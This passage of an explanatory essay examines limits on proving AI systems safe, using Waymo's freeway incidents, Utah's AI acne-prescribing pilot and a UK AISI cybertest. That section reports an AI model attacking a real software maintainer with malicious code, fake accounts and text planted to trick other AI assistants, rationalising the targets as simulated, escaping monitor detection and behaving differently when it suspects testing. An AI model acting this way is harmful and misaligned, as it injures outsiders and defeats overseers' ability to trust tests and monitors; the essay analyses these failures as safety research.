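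These worst cases may be rare. When Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% of those that could be classified were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps exposed all of the unsafe ones. But a random sample doesn't represent programs written to defeat a checker, which a capable agent might write if it were trying to evade its checker.

### Computing and knowing

Undecidability and the fork both seem to show that nobody can guarantee safety, so they are easy to confuse. In Pérez-Acle's theorem, the checker has the rules, the program's code and unlimited time, and the environment never changes. The obstacle is "computational, not informational" because the checker has all the information it needs, but no algorithm can always work out the consequences.

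At the fork, by contrast, the rover's program might be the single instruction "go left". Anyone can work out what that program will do, but nobody knows whether the left track will hold firm. A machine that could solve the halting problem would determine whether the Goldbach program halts, but it would be no help at the fork, where the rover needs information about the ground, such as a survey map.

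Designers can get around the computational limit by using only programs they can verify, since they don't have to judge every possible program. Pérez-Acle proved that a gatekeeper can meet all its obligations if there is a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The Linux operating system already has such a gatekeeper. It accepts small extension programs, known as eBPF programs, only if it can prove them safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Franco and Gershenson likewise say that their results do not rule out building safe agents.

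This restriction means rejecting some safe programs. Pérez-Acle checked every possible program of a very simple kind against the crude rule "approve it only if it contains no forbidden operation". The rule approved no unsafe programs, but it approved only 72% of the safe programs with three internal states and 47% of those with five. Better rules would approve more, but *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any fixed verifier must fail to verify some acceptable cases once they are complex enough, however much computing power it has.

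One version of this answer is to build only systems that are finite and certain to halt. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) attributes this proposal to Melo and colleagues (2025) and argues that a proof for one finite system does not extend to all of them, and that an AI that rewrites itself may become a different system. The paper proves that, for some ways of rewriting, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next rewrite will change its safety status. It concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

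That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which rules out a method that works for all systems but not a proof about a particular one. A rover could rewrite its route planner every night but keep a fixed speed limiter between the planner and the wheels. Engineers could prove once, from the limiter's code and a model of the motors, that no future planner will make the rover exceed two centimetres per second. They would also need information about the sand ahead to prove that this speed is slow enough for it.

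## How do claims about deployed AI systems stand up to these results?

A theorem about a learning agent states its assumptions. Companies and regulators that call a deployed system safe often leave theirs unstated, so anyone judging the claim has to ask for them:

1. Which environments does the claim cover? No guarantee holds in all of them.
2. What fallback does it assume is safe? Stopping and waiting are actions too, and somebody has to know what they lead to.
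3. Who can help, and do they know more than the system? A mentor who has never met the new conditions is guessing as well.
4. What can people undo, and how quickly?
5. What happens if an assumption fails? The vehicle that overestimated its brakes got no warning until it was too late to stop.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, supports its safety claim with crash counts. The company reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human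 drivers* (2026).

This is good evidence that the cars have so far been safer than human drivers on average. But on November 5, 2026, three of them drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. On November 11 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

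The crash record and the ban don't contradict each other, because a rare danger can have little effect on an average. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on every kind of road. Over 270 million miles they would have 270, and Waymo's cars, with 82% fewer, would have about 49. Now suppose one mile in 10,000 passes through a construction closure, and the cars are 50 times as dangerous there as human drivers. Those 27,000 miles would account for only one or two of the 49 crashes.

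The record also covers some conditions much better than others. Waymo first offered passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026, so the record includes only about half a year of them. Results may also differ between cities, and the title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, adds that the software and vehicles keep changing. Today's cars may therefore behave differently from those that drove many of the 270 million miles.

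Waymo knew before November that construction closures were a hazard. Similar incidents had led to the May pause, and the company made corrections before gradually resuming freeway rides in late July. According to the state, the cars kept entering closures. The corrections did not cover enough cases, although a particular closure may still have been unfamiliar to the cars because each has its own arrangement of cones and signs.

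#### When stopping is dangerous

When a self-driving car can't determine how to proceed, stopping is often a low-risk fallback on a city street, but on a freeway its safety depends far more on the drivers behind. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour, and about 104 metres from 65 miles per hour. A car stopped in a freeway lane just past a bend may not be visible from that far away. It could pull onto the shoulder instead, unless the construction has closed the shoulder. Once a car is inside a closure, both stopping and driving on may endanger workers.

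Remote staff can help a Waymo that runs into difficulty, but they can advise a parked car much more easily than they can prevent a collision at 65 miles per hour. The crash record measures the cars and the staff together, so past results would be a weaker guide if the fleet grew faster than the staff.

Waymo responded to the ban by retreating to conditions it considers safe. Its cars still give more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, while specialists sit behind the wheel for freeway tests. This resembles safe expansion with a mentor present. However, even a low risk per ride can add up over this many rides. If each ride had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious injury, half a million rides a week would cause about one every two weeks. At that rate, Waymo's cars could still be safer than human drivers, as it claims, but they would not meet the standard of a small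 total probability of irreparable error.

### Prescriptions for acne

A pilot in Utah restricts the environment much more tightly. On October 5, 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began letting an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne, under the three stages of physician review that Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Adults upload photographs of their faces and answer questions about their health, and the system then chooses a topical treatment. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it can select only from preapproved treatments. The pilot excludes oral medicines and severe acne.

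These limits answer two of the five questions well. Referring a patient to a doctor is a reasonable fallback, since mild acne can usually wait, and patients can stop using a cream that irritates their skin. But a short list of treatments limits what the system can do, not which patients it sees. If someone's rash is not acne, the main harm may come from a delay in finding the real cause, and stopping the cream would not make up for that.

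For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, the system issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, a physician reviews a sample each week. Accounts differ on when the second stage ends. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, describes it as covering the first 500 prescriptions, while KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* gives roughly the next 500 patients, which would make about 600 in all.

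The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a run of each length with no failures. The last column gives the chance that a run includes no patient with a problem that affects one in 2,000.

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate is at most (95% confidence) | Chance of never meeting the one-in-2,000 problem |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 78% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 74% |
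| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Testing a hundred cases would therefore reveal a common fault but probably not a rare one. Nolla's chief medical advisor told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The last row applies only if none of those cases failed and the patients were like those in the pilot.

The definition of failure also matters. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If they disagreed with 4%, they would disagree about four times in the first 100 patients, and the chance of no disagreements would be under 2%. But many disagreements may be harmless differences of opinion, so the count alone is weak evidence about serious errors.

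#### Counting cases or noticing new ones

Utah's schedule loosens as the system treats more patients. In the mentor theorems, an agent instead asks for help based on what it still has to learn, or how far a situation is from earlier ones. Such an agent might treat patient 40 alone because the case is routine, and ask about patient 4,000 because nothing like it has come up before. Utah's schedule requires a physician's approval for patient 40 regardless of the case, but for patient 4,000 only if something marks the case as unsuitable for the system.

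The pilot has some triggers of this kind. It sends severe or complex cases to a doctor and refers patients whose treatment isn't working to a clinician. These rules work only if the system identifies a case as complex or the trouble becomes visible at a follow-up. An unusual case that looks routine in the photographs would trigger neither rule at first. The reviewing physician might also miss it if they see only the same photographs and answers.

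The weekly samples resemble the random questions in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, except that the mentor in the theorem acts before any harm occurs, while these reviews come after the prescription. The reviews can improve later decisions and lead a doctor to correct a treatment that is still under way, but they can't prevent the first mistake.

Another Utah pilot, for prescription renewals, partly accounts for novelty. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A new class of drug therefore triggers full review again, but an unusual patient taking a familiar drug does not. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about this pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).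 The advocacy group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such schedules make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Episodic review may be acceptable for acne creams, but the objection is stronger when a single missed case can do permanent damage.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm. The company must also have an effective plan to minimize "both identified and potential risks". This requires it to watch for situations nobody has listed, but does not state a limit on the probability of harm. Liability gives the company a reason to be careful and may lead to compensation for a patient, but it does not make an injury reparable in the sense the theorems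 use.

### A software agent that attacked strangers

General software agents have far more possible actions than a prescribing system. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its usual practice at the time, and the model ran without its normal cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

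In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It created several fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting the code and planted text meant to trick other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the attack caused no real-world harm.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. A real maintainer and an invented one can look the same from a terminal, but unlike the rover at the fork, which had to risk one of two tracks, the model had a harmless option. It could have left the maintainer alone, whether real or not, and at worst it would have failed the exercise.

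#### Knowing better and doing it anyway

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

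With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every observed run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs, a sample small enough that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. They note that such an instruction would normally appear in the user or system prompt, where a model might give it more weight.

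Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between what they said and what they did.

The models' reasoning helps explain the gap. Models explicitly considered harm to real people in 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue. The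 researchers see this as evidence that the model engaged in motivated reasoning.

#### Which failures came from unfamiliarity?

Detecting new situations would not have been enough to stop Mythos 5 in the replays. It had the relevant information and, when asked, usually drew the right conclusion. The mentor theorems assume that an agent will use what it learns, because the algorithm specifies how an answer changes its next action. Nothing guarantees this for a trained model, so its answers to questions about harm are weak evidence of what it will do during a difficult task.

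Unfamiliarity may still have played a part. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they could not test this without details of how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, the situation was new relative to that training, even though the model understood it well enough to describe the harm.

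Four other incidents are better examples of a false world model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models received instructions saying they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had actually connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorized access to real systems. An agent that believed the designers' false description had reason to think its actions could not affect anyone outside the test, so it could have done damage even while obeying its instructions perfectly.

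These incidents were also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of them. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Recovery plans that begin when somebody notices a problem can therefore start months late. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare portal. If an outsider reads private records in such a breach, fixing the vulnerability does not make them private again.

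A supervisor can also be misled. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor for reviewing transcripts would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior, because the model's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify it. A mentor who relies on the agent's account of the situation has only the information in that account.

For this reason, the institute argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. A closed network protects outsiders from both misaligned and confused models, as long as it really is closed. The four misconfigured tests show how this can fail. Many useful agents also need to reach the outside world, so their developers cannot rely on isolation alone.

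### Generalization without room for mistakes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the same difficulty for much more capable systems in the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He calls it "generalization without room for mistakes". In his terms, a "dangerous input" is a situation that gives an AI a real chance to escape human control and do catastrophic harm. People can train and test the AI on safe inputs, but they cannot directly check what it would do with a dangerous one without running that risk. They may not get another try if the AI takes the opportunity.

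In the terms of the theorems, a dangerous input is a fork with a trap on one side, and the designers have to choose an AI before they can see which way it will go. Carlsmith lists five things that make their position worse:

- They may be unable to judge the AI's behavior even on safe inputs, for instance when it takes many complicated actions in a field they don't understand.
- They may recognize bad behavior and still fail to train it away.
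- They cannot create some harmless situations for testing, such as a world in which someone has really cured cancer.
- The AI may actively work against their safety efforts, for example by pretending to share their aims.
- They cannot see clearly how the AI reaches its decisions.

He adds that fewer tests are safe as an AI becomes more capable. A system with strong enough hacking skills might be dangerous to run behind most existing computer defenses. The AISI test is a modest example, since a routine feature of the institute's tests turned out to be unsafe with 2026 models. In safe expansion, by contrast, the safe set grows.

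#### A friend and a moon landing

Carlsmith does not think the problem is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, even if Bob has never had one. Engineers landed people on the Moon on the first attempt. An AI also only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every imaginable one.

Bob's clean record alone cannot support that confidence. If none of Carlsmith's meetings with Bob gave Bob an opportunity to kill him, then they were tests in the wrong conditions for the rule of three, however many there were. The confidence comes from what Carlsmith knows about people in general and Bob in particular. He has seen how Bob treats others when Bob could gain from small betrayals, and he assumes that Bob's character will be the same when the stakes are higher. Carlsmith is combining prior knowledge with a kind of local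 generalization. That makes trust reasonable, but it isn't a guarantee, since some people do betray their friends.

It is harder to trust an AI in the same way. Mythos 5 gave the right answers about harm and then attacked, so what it said was a poor guide to what it did. However, researchers found this in a simulator, without endangering anyone. Carlsmith expects such behavioral studies to be very powerful, because people can test an AI far more often, cheaply and systematically than they could test Bob.

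That advantage holds only if the AI behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it was too aware of being in a simulation. They also think that Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked, may have done better partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested. If a system can always tell a test from real use, passing every test gives no upper bound on how often it will fail in real use.

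Several of the assumptions that make safety theorems possible held for the moon landing. Engineers knew the laws of motion and could bound many of the errors in their models. Earlier Apollo flights had rehearsed most of the journey. For much of the descent, the crew could fall back on aborting the landing and returning to the ship in orbit. Some risk remained, but the Moon's gravity was the same whether or not anyone was testing it. If an AI behaves differently when tested, its test results are a less reliable guide to how it will behave once deployed.

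The third reason agrees best with the theorems, which also can be proved only when the class of environments is small enough. Designers can shrink that class by limiting what an AI can reach, but to rely on the result, they still need to know which dangerous inputs remain. They may not know this in a first-contact deployment, and the four misconfigured tests show that people can be wrong about it even in an environment they built.

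The impossibility results do not refute Carlsmith, who offers his approach as a way to break the problem into parts, not as a solution. They imply that justified confidence in a first attempt has to rest on some knowledge about the AI or its environment. They do not imply that the attempt will fail, since a rover that takes the left track at an unfamiliar fork may well survive. Carlsmith's essay is largely about how to get the necessary knowledge. He hopes to establish that an AI follows instructions on safe inputs and is not faking its good behavior, and then to study comparable transitions where mistakes are tolerable.

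Carlsmith also recognizes that one success is not enough, because each move to a new set of dangerous inputs is another try. As on the rover's long drive, the total risk stays small only if the risk of each try falls fast enough. He says it might fall because an early success is evidence that the method works, and because a trustworthy AI could help with later steps. But later systems will be more capable, which leaves fewer safe ways to test them.
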